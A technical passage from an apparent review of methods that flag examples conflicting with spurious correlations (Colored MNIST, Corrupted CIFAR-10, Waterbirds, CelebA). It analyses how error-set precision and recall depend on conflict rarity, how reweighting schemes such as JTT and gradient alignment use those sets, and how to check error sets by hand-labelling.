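As conflicting examples become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the error set, even if the method that builds it flags conflicting and aligned examples at the same rates as before. Suppose a method flags 90% of the conflicting examples (R = 0.9) and 1% of the aligned ones (F = 0.01) in a dataset of 100,000.

| Conflict share (π) | Conflicting examples | Correct flags | False flags | Size of error set | Precision |
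|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 5,450 | 83% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |

As the conflict share π falls, the number of correct flags falls in proportion, but the number of false flags hardly changes because nearly all examples in every row are aligned. Once false flags greatly outnumber correct ones, precision is roughly πR/F, so halving π also halves precision.

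Better recall helps little at that point. When π is 0.1%, raising recall from 90% to 100% improves precision only from 8% to 9%, while halving the false-flag rate improves it to 15%. Content moderators have the same problem when they use a language model to estimate how many posts break a platform's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a rule that 0.1% of content breaks. A model that finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else produces about as many false detections as true ones.

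For half the error set to consist of conflicting examples, F must be about πR. When 0.01% of examples conflict, there can be at most nine false flags per 100,000 examples.

This assumes that R and F stay the same as π falls. They might not, because the identification model trains on the same data, and making conflicting examples rarer changes what it learns.

### One method at four conflict shares

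Zhao and colleagues reported the precision and recall of their two-network method at conflict shares from 5% down to 0.5%. They kept the same thresholds at every share, so the differences don't come from retuning. The table shows their results for the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a corruption such as snow or a change of contrast. They don't report F, but we can work it out by rearranging the precision formula:

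$$F = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times R \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

| π | Precision | Recall | F (inferred) | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 0.19% | 2,310 | 89 |
| 2% | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.16% | 942 | 79 |
| 1% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 0.13% | 466 | 66 |
| 0.5% | 76.0% | 94.8% | 0.15% | 237 | 75 |

(The last two columns assume the usual 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.)

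Precision fell by 20 points because there were a tenth as many conflicting images to find but about as many false flags as before. The method itself did not get worse, since its recall rose slightly and its false-flag rate stayed between about 0.13% and 0.19%. From the recall and false-flag rate at 5%, one would predict a precision of 71% at 0.5%, close to the measured 76%.

The second version of the dataset, which uses noise and blur as the corruptions, shows the same pattern. Precision fell from 99.2% to 93.3%, while recall stayed between 94% and 95%. The false-flag rate was lower than in the first version and stayed between about 0.03% and 0.04%.

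Extrapolating from the first version's R and F at a 0.5% conflict share, precision at a 0.1% share would be about 39%. The method would flag 47 of the 50 conflicting images and about 75 aligned ones. With the lowest F in the table, precision would be 42%, and with the highest, 34%.

### The share at which half the set is wrong

The same calculation gives a break-even share for any method, meaning the conflict share at which exactly half of its error set would be conflicting:

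$$\pi^* = \frac{F}{R+F}$$

Below this share, most flagged examples are aligned. The table compares several methods from earlier sections, again assuming that R and F do not change.

| Method and dataset | R | F | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 94.8% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Two networks, Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 94.8% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
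| Two networks, biased CelebA | 50.0% | 0.13% | 0.3% |
| Two networks, Waterbirds | 65.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| JTT, Waterbirds (reconstructed) | 49% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Blur test, Waterbirds | 70.4% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| BiasEnsemble's filter, BFFHQ | 75.6% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

The rows show that the 1% false-flag rate in the opening example is realistic for photographs. If the two-network method kept its Waterbirds rates, its precision would fall from the measured 77.7% at a conflict share of 5% to about 40% at 1% and 6% at 0.1%. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the cut-offs serve different purposes and Zhao and colleagues balanced the classes in their versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

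### Rarer exceptions, stronger reliance on the shortcut

Having fewer conflicting examples also has an opposing effect. The identification model learns from these examples that the shortcut can fail, so with fewer of them it relies on the shortcut more and should misclassify a larger share of those that remain. Zhao and colleagues' results on Colored MNIST show this clearly.

| π | Precision | Recall | Conflicting digits missed | Ordinary network's accuracy when colour is no help |
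|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 900 of 3,000 | 85.7% |
| 2% | 99.9% | 84.8% | 182 of 1,200 | 73.6% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 89.3% | 64 of 600 | 60.7% |
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 92.7% | 22 of 300 | 45.4% |

The last column suggests why recall rises. At 5%, an ordinary network learns to recognise most digits whatever their colour. Even an identification model designed to rely on colour probably learns some of this, so it labels some green zeros correctly, which keeps them out of the error set. At 0.5%, it has far fewer conflicting examples from which to learn shapes.

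On Corrupted CIFAR-10, recall had little room to improve because the identification model already misclassified nearly all the conflicting images. Objects are much harder to recognise than digits, and an ordinary network scored only 44.9% on the first version's test images even when 5% of the training images were conflicting.

Stronger reliance on the shortcut can also reduce false flags, because the model becomes more confident about aligned examples. On Colored MNIST, the inferred false-flag rate fell from about 0.019% at a conflict share of 5% to 0.002% at 2%, and stayed there at lower shares. In a training set of 60,000 digits, that is about eleven false flags falling to one. The smaller rate is approximate because the published precisions are rounded to a tenth of a point. On both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the false-flag rate was also highest at 5%, though only slightly.

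To keep precision constant while π falls from 5% to 0.5%, the ratio R/F has to grow about tenfold. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so most of that growth has to come from fewer false flags. The ratio grew more than tenfold on Colored MNIST, but by less than a third on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

#### The same two forces in a linear model

*NeuronTune* (2025) analyses a simple linear model that uses one task feature and one shortcut. Its formula for the share of conflicting examples among a class's errors is the usual precision formula, with

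$$R = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(2z-1)\mu}{\sigma_0}\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z is the weight the model puts on the shortcut, μ is the average strength of its predictions on aligned examples, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the noise in its predictions on conflicting and aligned examples. When the shortcut is much less noisy than the task feature, $2z-1$ is close to $1-4\pi$, so it rises from 0.80 at a conflict share of 5% to 0.98 at 0.5%. If μ/σ₀ stays at 1, recall rises from 79% to 84%.

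The model relies more on the shortcut as conflicting examples become rarer, but the effect levels off quickly. *NeuronTune* proves that more than half of the misclassified examples are conflicting, but the proof assumes that F is close to zero. For any fixed F above zero, the result fails once π is small enough.

#### Removing conflicting examples on purpose

Lee and colleagues tested the effect more directly by removing conflicting examples from the identification model's training data. About 1% of the examples in the full datasets were conflicting. The table gives the second network's accuracy on test images where the shortcut didn't help.

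| Conflicting examples left for the identification model | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |

On each dataset, removing the first 40% of the conflicting examples produced roughly two thirds of the total gain. Even a few hundred conflicting examples, or fewer than a hundred on Dogs & Cats, were evidently enough to weaken an identification model's reliance on the shortcut.

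This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it probably overstates how much natural rarity would help. The identification model never trains on the removed examples, so it cannot memorise them. When conflicting examples are naturally rare, they all remain in the training set, where the model can memorise them. Lee and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the second network rather than the precision or recall of an error set.

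The experiment suggests that making conflicting examples rare only for the identification model would keep the benefit of rarity without its drawback. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) takes this further by training the identification model on generated images that contain the shortcut, then using it to classify the real training images. Because the model has not trained on the real images, it cannot have memorised the conflicting ones. To reduce false flags, a misclassified image counts as conflicting only if its loss is also more than a chosen number of standard deviations above average. Neither step changes how many conflicting images the real data contain, so precision still depends on π.

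### Opposite trends on digits and objects

Which force is stronger depends on the dataset. The table gives the precision of the early-training version of self-influence that Jung and colleagues proposed. They flagged exactly as many examples as there were conflicting ones, so precision equals recall.

| π | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 38% |
| 2% | 83% | 50% |
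| 5% | 44% | 60% |

As conflicting examples become rarer, precision more than doubles on Colored MNIST and falls by over a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10, probably because the tasks differ in difficulty. With 5% conflicting examples, an ordinary network in the experiments ended up classifying 96.3% of the digits correctly when colour was no help. Five epochs may be enough for it to learn a lot about shapes, so conflicting digits no longer stand out. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the corresponding figure was only 40.2%. There the network relies on the corruption at every proportion of conflicting images, so making these images rarer mostly makes them harder to find among the others.

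Although precision fell on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the ranking did not necessarily get worse. When 5% of the images were conflicting, flagged images were 12 times as likely to be conflicting as a random image, and at 0.5% they were 77 times as likely. Part of that increase comes from flagging only a tenth as many images, since the top of a ranking is usually its most accurate part.

I would be careful with trends based on so few conflict shares, though. When Jung and colleagues trained the network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, precision on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was 63% when 0.5% of examples conflicted, 20% at 2% and 42% at 5%. Neither force explains that pattern. At 0.5%, this simpler version also clearly beat the one designed for the task.

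### Flagging a fixed number

In practice no one knows how many conflicting examples there are, so some methods flag a fixed number, $k$. If $k$ is larger than the number of conflicting examples in a dataset of $n$, precision cannot exceed

$$\frac{\pi n}{k}.$$

Jung and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring images in each of the ten classes of Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1,000 in total. From this and the size of the training set, about 45,000 images, we can calculate the limit and the approximate recall.

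| π | Conflicting images | Highest possible precision | Actual precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 225 | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| 1% | 450 | 45% | 25% | 55% |
| 2% | 900 | 90% | 47% | 52% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 100% | 76% | 34% |

As conflicting images become rarer, precision falls but recall rises, so precision alone makes the method look worse than it is. At 0.5%, the list contains more than half of all the conflicting images, and precision is low because the list is too long for so few of them. At 5%, a list of 1,000 has to leave out more than half of the 2,250 conflicting images even if every flag is correct.

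Keeping only the images that appear in the lists from all three random starts shortens the list most when conflicting images are rarest, and it doesn't require knowing π.

| π | Images in all three lists | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 202 | 46% | 41% |
| 1% | 267 | 68% | 40% |
| 2% | 388 | 86% | 37% |
| 5% | 430 | 97% | 18% |

With 0.5% conflicting examples, a single list contained about 133 conflicting images and 867 aligned ones, while the shared list contained about 92 and 110. Requiring agreement therefore removed 87% of the false flags and 31% of the correct ones, which is worthwhile if precision matters more than recall. Even with this requirement, precision fell by half as the share of conflicting examples dropped from 5% to 0.5%.

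On Colored MNIST, the precision of the shared list was 73% with 5% conflicting digits, 97% with 2%, 85% with 1% and 68% with 0.5%. The two forces together would produce this peak in the middle. At 5% the network has probably learned too much about the digits, and at 0.5% there are too few conflicting digits to fill the lists.

The same procedure reached a precision of 66% on BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting examples, so an error set can be mostly correct for photographs of faces at that share. A single list held 200 faces, more than twice the number of conflicting ones, so its precision could not have been above about 48%. Jung and colleagues don't give the size of the shared list for BFFHQ, so it may have contained most of the conflicting faces or only a few.

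### Below 0.5%

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure an error set's precision or recall when conflicting examples make up between zero and 0.5% of the training data. Recent work mostly uses the established settings. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) tests Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and Mertia and colleagues also go no lower than 0.5% on BFFHQ. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with as few as 30 conflicting digits in 60,000, but they used the true labels to identify those digits.

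Extrapolating from 0.5% is risky for two reasons besides possible changes in R and F. The simpler one is that the counts become very small. With ten conflicting examples, finding or missing one changes recall by ten points. Even if a method independently has a 90% chance of finding each example, its recall will vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 9 points. One run at such a low share would be weak evidence of how good a method is.

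Groups also disappear before the conflict share reaches zero. If the conflicting digits in Colored MNIST are spread at random over its 90 minority groups, the expected number of empty groups is

$$90\left(1-\frac{1}{90}\right)^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of conflicting digits.

| π | Conflicting digits in 60,000 | Minority groups expected to be empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 46 |
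| 0.05% | 30 | 64 |

When conflicting examples make up 0.1% of the data, an error set could therefore have 100% recall and still contain no examples from half of the minority groups. It might include a green zero but no green seven, because the data contain none. Anyone building an error set from very rare conflicting examples should count how many groups have any examples, at least on benchmarks whose labels allow it.

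### When the correlation is complete

At π = 0, there are no conflicting examples, so recall is undefined. Any non-empty error set has zero precision, however low the false-flag rate.

The error set usually looks much as it did before. With a false-flag rate of 1%, 100,000 aligned examples produce about 1,000 flags, and adding ten conflicting examples raises the total to about 1,009. If each aligned example were flagged independently, the number of false flags would have a standard deviation of about 31, so a difference of nine would be too small to detect. Even a much larger difference would be useful only to someone who already knew F precisely.

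The flagged examples are then aligned ones that are mislabeled or hard for the model to classify. Finding misclassified examples is therefore not evidence that the data contain any counterexamples to the shortcut.

An empty error set doesn't establish that the training data has no conflicting examples either. If the shortcut is very easy to learn, as on Colored MNIST, an identification model may make almost no errors on aligned examples, so at π = 0 it would flag almost nothing. But a network trained long enough to memorise every conflicting example also makes no errors on the training data.

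Methods that examine errors on separate data can have the same problem. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a model's errors to identify which of its internal features correspond to a shortcut. The useful errors occur when the model misses a class because the shortcut is absent, or wrongly predicts it because the shortcut is present. On Colored MNIST, the results were less reliable when the separate data had the same correlation as the training data, because these errors were rarer. If the correlation is complete in both, there are no such errors.

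Zhao and colleagues accept that their method does not apply when the correlation is complete. For that case, they suggest methods that discourage a network from relying only on easy features, such as spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. In their own tests, spectral decoupling did about as well as ordinary training at conflict shares from 5% to 0.5%, which gives little reason to expect much from it at zero, where they did not test it.

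*BiasEdit* (2026) tested training sets with no conflicting examples. Existing methods did very well on aligned test images, but their accuracy on conflicting ones was often worse than random guessing. We should expect this from a model that has learned the shortcut, because following it gives the wrong answer on every conflicting image. *BiasEdit* improves on these methods by detecting likely shortcuts and editing training images to break the correlation, which creates the conflicting examples that the original data lacks.

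## How accurate an error set must be for retraining to help

An error set is a means to an end, which is a second network that does better on the minority groups. In JTT's second stage, each flagged example appears λ times per epoch and every other example once, and a new network trains on the enlarged dataset. This amounts to minimising

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

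Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training. Liu and colleagues tuned λ on group-labelled validation data and chose 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA, and 6 for both MultiNLI and CivilComments.

### What repetition does to the data

A fraction R of the conflicting examples appear λ times and the rest appear once, so the average conflicting example appears $1+(\lambda-1)R$ times. For aligned examples the average is $1+(\lambda-1)F$. The conflicting share of the reweighted data is therefore

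$$W = \frac{\pi\,[1+(\lambda-1)R]}{\pi\,[1+(\lambda-1)R] + (1-\pi)\,[1+(\lambda-1)F]}.$$

Take 100,000 examples, with R = 90%, F = 1% and λ = 100.

| π | Copies of conflicting examples | Copies of aligned examples | Conflicting share (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 × 100 + 100 = 90,100 | 990 × 100 + 98,010 = 197,010 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 × 100 + 10 = 9,010 | 999 × 100 + 98,901 = 198,801 | 4.3% |

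Repeating minority examples raises their share of the training data to nearly a third if they start at 1%, but if they start at 0.1%, more than 95% of the data still supports the shortcut.

A larger λ doesn't solve this. As λ grows, W approaches the precision of the error set, which is 48% in the first case and 8% in the second. With λ = 1,000, W reaches only 7.6% in the 0.1% case. For W to get back to 31%, the false-flag rate would also have to fall tenfold, to 0.1%, and the network would then train on each of the 90 flagged conflicting examples 1,000 times per epoch.

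### The argument for recall

Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to an aligned image does much less harm than missing a conflicting one. The evidence comes from the blur test on Waterbirds, which had 70.4% recall but only 36.6% precision, so most flagged images were aligned. Kumar split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained a network, sampling equally from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain from using the true groups, which gave 85.8%.

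JTT's results also show that gains can be large even when precision is low. In the table, precision and share are for the worst group only. The share after reweighting is calculated from the published recall, precision and λ.

| Dataset | Precision | Worst group's share, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary and JTT | Average accuracy, ordinary and JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 19.1% | 1.2%, 16% | 72.6%, 86.7% | 97.3%, 93.3% |
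| CelebA | 9.4% | 0.9%, 8% | 47.2%, 81.1% | 95.6%, 88.0% |
| CivilComments | 7.8% | 0.9%, 3% | 57.4%, 69.3% | 92.6%, 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 2.2% | 1.0%, 1.7% | 67.9%, 72.6% | 82.4%, 78.6% |

The gain was smallest on MultiNLI, where the error set had the lowest precision and reweighting hardly changed the worst group's share. The extra weight on other examples lowered average accuracy on every dataset.

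The blur result is also weaker evidence for recall than it looks. Drawing equally from the four sets also balances the two classes, and Kumar did not test class balancing without the flags. The two minority groups improved by very different amounts, although recall was about 70% for both. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points on waterbirds on land and by 3.2 points on landbirds on water, from 77.8% to 81.0%. Using the true groups gave 89.7% on landbirds on water.

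The group counts suggest two reasons. About half of the flagged waterbirds were conflicting, compared with only a third of the flagged landbirds. Class balancing also favoured the waterbirds. Together, these raised the share of draws that were waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 13%, while the share that were landbirds on water rose only from 3.8% to about 9%.

### The argument for precision

Jung and colleagues warn that upweighting an aligned example by mistake can strengthen the shortcut, since the shortcut gives the right answer on that image. Zhao and colleagues also put precision first, and they treat recall as a way to make the flagged examples more varied.

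Jung and colleagues' experiments on Corrupted CIFAR-10 test this fairly directly. They took a network already trained with SelecMix, another debiasing method, and fine-tuned it for 100 updates. They gave the loss on flagged examples a weight of 1 and the loss on an equal number of randomly chosen other examples a weight of 0.1. They compared a single list of 1,000 flagged images with the smaller set of images that appeared in all three of their lists. Recall is calculated from their counts.

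| π | Accuracy before fine-tuning | One list: precision, recall | Accuracy | All three lists: precision, recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37.6% | 13%, 59% | 36.4% | 46%, 41% | 38.7% |
| 1% | 40.1% | 25%, 55% | 40.8% | 68%, 40% | 46.2% |
| 2% | 47.5% | 47%, 52% | 49.6% | 86%, 37% | 52.7% |
| 5% | 54.9% | 76%, 34% | 59.3% | 97%, 18% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 97%, 11% | 68.0% | 99.9%, 5% | 66.7% |

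At a conflict share of 1%, the smaller set contained fewer conflicting images but gave 5.4 points higher accuracy. At 5%, the two sets did about equally well. At 20%, where the larger set was also almost all correct, the smaller set did worse because it had lost half of the useful examples. Precision therefore mattered more than recall when most flags were wrong, but less when nearly all were right.

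At 0.5%, fine-tuning on the longer list gave slightly lower accuracy than no fine-tuning. This would be expected if false flags strengthened the shortcut, but the difference is only 1.2 points, and the two accuracies have standard errors of 0.3 and 0.8.

This way of retraining is particularly sensitive to precision because it puts about 90% of the weight on the flagged set. JTT repeats flagged examples but keeps the others at full weight, so wrongly flagged examples change the overall mix less abruptly.

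### Recall when precision is high

Zhao and colleagues ran the complementary test. They adjusted the cut-offs of seven detection methods until precision was similar, then retrained with each error set. Their second stage, gradient alignment, replaces the fixed λ with a weight that changes in every batch. With $p_y$ as the probability that the network gives to the correct label, an example's pull on the network's outputs is proportional to $1-p_y$. Gradient alignment multiplies the loss on unflagged examples by

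$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} (1-p_y)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{unflagged}} (1-p_y)},$$

where γ is a constant between 1 and 2. The two sets then have a similar total effect throughout training, however different their sizes.

The table gives the results on Colored MNIST with 2% conflicting examples. Accuracy is for test images in which colour and digit are unrelated.

| How they flagged examples | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
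|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained ordinary network | 90.9% | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Early stopping, as in JTT | 96.4% | 2.2% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary network, averaged over epochs | 98.5% | 5.5% | 62.7% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 98.6% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| The same, averaged over epochs | 98.9% | 45.7% | 86.3% |
| Confident examples only | 99.8% | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| The same with two networks | 99.9% | 84.8% | 89.5% |
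| No error set (ordinary training) | – | – | 73.6% |

An error set can therefore be more than 98% correct and still make the second network worse than ordinary training. The first row implies that about ten of the 1,200 conflicting digits were flagged, along with one false flag. The other 1,190 were left unflagged, so gradient alignment reduced their weight along with that of the aligned digits. The network could also quickly memorise the eleven flagged images, after which r would be close to zero and the rest of the data would have almost no effect on training.

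This harm is probably specific to gradient alignment. With the same eleven flagged examples and λ = 100, JTT's second stage would raise the share of conflicting examples from 2% to 3.6%, a small improvement. Low recall would limit how much JTT helps but should do little damage.

The benefit of recall also levels off. Raising recall from 23.4% to 45.7% added almost ten points, whereas raising it from 45.7% to 84.8% added about three. Once the error set contains several hundred varied counterexamples, adding more helps less.

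On biased CelebA, precision was about 79% for every method, but recall varied. Accuracy was 77.4% with ordinary training, 78.9% at a recall of 1.5%, 86.2% at 20.6% and 89.1% at 50.0%. Recall clearly mattered there too, and accuracy improved greatly even when about one in five flagged examples was flagged wrongly.

Precision is roughly constant across these experiments, so we can't use them to determine whether it matters less than recall. They do show that precision alone isn't enough to judge an error set.

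### The share of weight on conflicting examples

W is a more useful guide to retraining than precision or recall alone because it depends on both. It can also be calculated for methods that give every example its own weight. The table gives W for Waterbirds. The last two rows come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, which proposed POTER and compared two ways of weighting training images by their similarity to the same reference images.

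| Experiment | Weighting | Conflicting share of weight | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | None | 5% | 57.3% |
| Kumar | Blur test | 22% | 80.8% |
| Kumar | True groups | 50% | 85.8% |
| POTER paper | Distance to nearest reference images | 9% | 76.7% |
| POTER paper | Optimal transport (POTER) | 36% | 90.9% |

Within each experiment, accuracy rose with the conflicting share. Accuracies are less comparable between the two experiments because their training settings differed. In Kumar's experiment, the first 17-point increase in that share produced most of the accuracy gain, so an error set may be worth using even if it doesn't fully balance the data.

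### False flags that help

Putting more weight on conflicting images does not always help, though. Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from JTT's error set, which should have raised its precision for conflicting images from about 46% to 97%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

They link this to the rarity of waterbirds, which make up only 23% of the training images. Based on the reconstructed error set, with λ = 100, waterbirds carry 64% of the weight in the standard set and 36% when the false flags are removed.

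In the standard reweighted data, waterbirds are the more common class on both backgrounds, so the background predicts the label poorly. Without the false flags, landbirds carry 87% of the weight among images with water, and waterbirds carry 56% among images with land. This reverses the original shortcut, so a network could learn to associate water with landbirds.

A smaller λ might avoid this. With the cleaner error set, a λ of about 40 would give conflicting and aligned images equal weight. Liu and colleagues also removed either all the aligned or all the conflicting examples from the error sets for Waterbirds and CelebA. They found that each change substantially lowered worst-group accuracy, but acknowledge that this may be partly because they kept λ and the other settings fixed. Showing that the false flags were useful would therefore require tuning λ again after cleaning the error set.

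CivilComments is a clearer case of class balancing. JTT's error set there nearly matches the set of toxic comments, so upweighting it by λ = 6 raises toxic comments from 11% of the data to about 43%. Worst-group accuracy reached 69.3%, close to the 69.9% of Group DRO, which uses group labels. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes alone does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

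Another test on Waterbirds replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the mix of groups matters more than which images are in the set. But JTT had flagged 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so a random replacement would contain mostly the same birds, and the test could hardly have shown that the choice of images matters for the worst group.

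### When there are too few examples to learn from

When only a small share of training examples conflict with the spurious correlation, poor results can come from bad detection or from having too few conflicting examples. Zhao and colleagues ran gradient alignment both with their own flags and with the true labels for which examples conflict, so we can separate the two causes.

| Dataset | π | Ordinary training | Their flags | True labels |
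|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 85.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 60.7% | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 5% | 44.9% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 0.5% | 17.9% | 35.0% | 33.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 5% | 42.7% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 0.5% | 17.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% |

Perfect detection would have added almost nothing in most of these cases. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy with the true labels fell by nearly 28 points as the share of conflicting images fell from 5% to 0.5%, because too few of those images were left. The flags' precision also fell, from 96% to 76%, but that can't explain the drop, since the network with true labels did no better. On photographs, where detection is worse, true labels helped somewhat more, adding 1.8 points on Waterbirds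 and 2.8 on CelebA.

Zhao and colleagues then made conflicting digits much rarer in Colored MNIST. They again gave gradient alignment the true labels, and the fixed-weight method used them too. Their tables list these gradient alignment results as "GA" and use "ECS+GA" for gradient alignment with their own flags.

| Conflicting digits in 60,000 | π | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Gradient alignment |
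|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.3% | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

Thirty known counterexamples raised accuracy from near chance (10%) to more than 50%, even though they could cover at most 30 of the 90 minority groups. A network can therefore learn a lot from very few conflicting examples, but this result doesn't show whether an error set would include them.

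The second stage also matters more as conflicting examples become rarer. A fixed λ would have to be about 2,000 to give 30 digits the same total weight as the other 59,970. The network soon memorises images repeated this heavily, and they then have almost no effect on training, while the aligned images still affect it. Gradient alignment counters this by reducing the weight of the aligned images.

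The same problem appears at higher conflict shares if training runs too long. With 1% conflicting digits and the two-network flags, fixed weights gave 84.2% at the best epoch and 67.4% at the last, while gradient alignment gave 86.4% and 84.6%. Without group-labelled validation data, users of JTT's second stage cannot reliably choose the best epoch, so 67.4% may be the more realistic figure for fixed weights.

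Similar precision can also lead to very different gains. When Jung and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks, their flagged sets were 64% correct on Waterbirds and 66% correct on BFFHQ. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.7% to 87.6%, but accuracy on the conflicting BFFHQ faces rose only from 53.5% to 56.0%. BFFHQ had 96 conflicting faces in a much larger dataset, which may partly explain the smaller gain, but the tasks and networks also differed.

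POTER's October 2026 result looks far better. Its worst-group accuracy on two-class Colored MNIST, with the usual label noise removed, was 95.1% with 1% conflicting examples, only slightly below the 97.3% it reached with 5%. The two-class version's 300 or so conflicting training digits belong to two minority groups, about 150 each, whereas 600 conflicting digits in the ten-class version average fewer than seven per group.

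POTER also relies on group-labelled reference images rather than an error set. Half of the 10,000 validation digits conflict with the shortcut, so the reference set can contain more than ten times as many conflicting digits as the training data. The method may not need nearly that many, since a reference set of about 60 images still gave 89.8% on Waterbirds, but even a small set has to be labelled by group.

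## How to check an error set when the groups are unknown

Most real datasets have no group labels, so estimating the precision or recall of an error set requires labeling some examples by hand. A hundred labels give a usable estimate of precision, but estimating recall can take more than ten thousand.

### Labelling a sample of the error set

To check an error set, a researcher can draw a random sample and ask someone to identify each example's true class and the class the shortcut points to. Comparing these answers with the recorded labels sorts the sample into mislabelled, conflicting and hard majority examples.

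The annotator shouldn't see the recorded label, because it is easy to agree with "waterbird" when the bird is a distant blur. Mixing in some unflagged examples without saying which they are also helps. Some cases will be unclear, and a fourth pile for them is better than a forced choice. Delzer and Bender, for example, used microscope images of ovarian follicles in which the shortcut was size, and many follicles were close to the boundary between small and large.

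The blur test on Waterbirds flagged 462 images, of which 169 (36.6%) were conflicting. Someone who didn't know this and labelled 100 of them would find about 37 conflicting ones. With $\hat p$ as the fraction found and $n$ as the sample size, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.37 \pm 0.095,$$

or 27.5% to 46.5%. That is enough to conclude that most flags are wrong. (The sample is more than a fifth of this small set, so the true margin is nearer 8 points.) Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. When the sample contains only a few conflicting examples, the Wilson interval is more reliable than this formula. For 8 in 100 it runs from 4% to 15%.

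I would report precision separately for each class, because the overall figure can hide a large difference between them. In JTT's Waterbirds error set, as reconstructed earlier, overall precision is 46%, but 94% of the flagged landbirds conflict with their background and only 26% of the flagged waterbirds do.

### If nobody knows the shortcut

An annotator can't answer the second question without knowing what the shortcut is. One way to find candidates is to caption the images automatically and look for words that go with errors. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, extracted nouns and adjectives from such captions and scored each word for each class by

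$$\tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy on images with the word}}{\text{accuracy on images without it}}\right|.$$

If accuracy is 50% with a word and 100% without it, its score is 0.6. The ten highest-scoring words included "pool", "pond", "beach" and "water" for landbirds, and "forest", "tree" and "branch" for waterbirds. It is safer to compute the scores on held-out images, because every word would score zero on training images that the network has memorised.

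Asking a language model to guess the shortcut from the class names is riskier. Mertia and colleagues point out that one of the two shortcuts in UrbanCars comes from how its makers composed the pictures, so general knowledge doesn't suggest it. A method that relied on such guesses had a worst-group accuracy of 3.2%, compared with 38.7% for a plain linear classifier on the same features. These guesses therefore need checking against the images too.

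Another approach is to group images by the regions the network relies on. Delzer and Bender did this with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heat maps of the network's decisions. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. On tissue images, where the shortcut was a colour cast, it instead picked out a black bar that covered part of some images.

In the smiling-faces dataset, the shortcut was a watermark's opacity. The method assigned 30 non-smiling faces to a minority group that had ten members. Six of the assignments were correct, a precision of 20% and a recall of 60%. Even this result required drawing the clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels.

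### Why recall is much harder to estimate

Take the earlier case of 100 conflicting examples in 100,000, where the error set had 1,089 examples and 90% recall. Someone could label the whole set and find the 90 conflicting ones. The other ten are among the 98,911 unflagged examples, and labelling 1,000 of those at random finds

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{10}{98{,}911} \approx 0.1$$

of them on average. Nine times out of ten, the search finds nothing.

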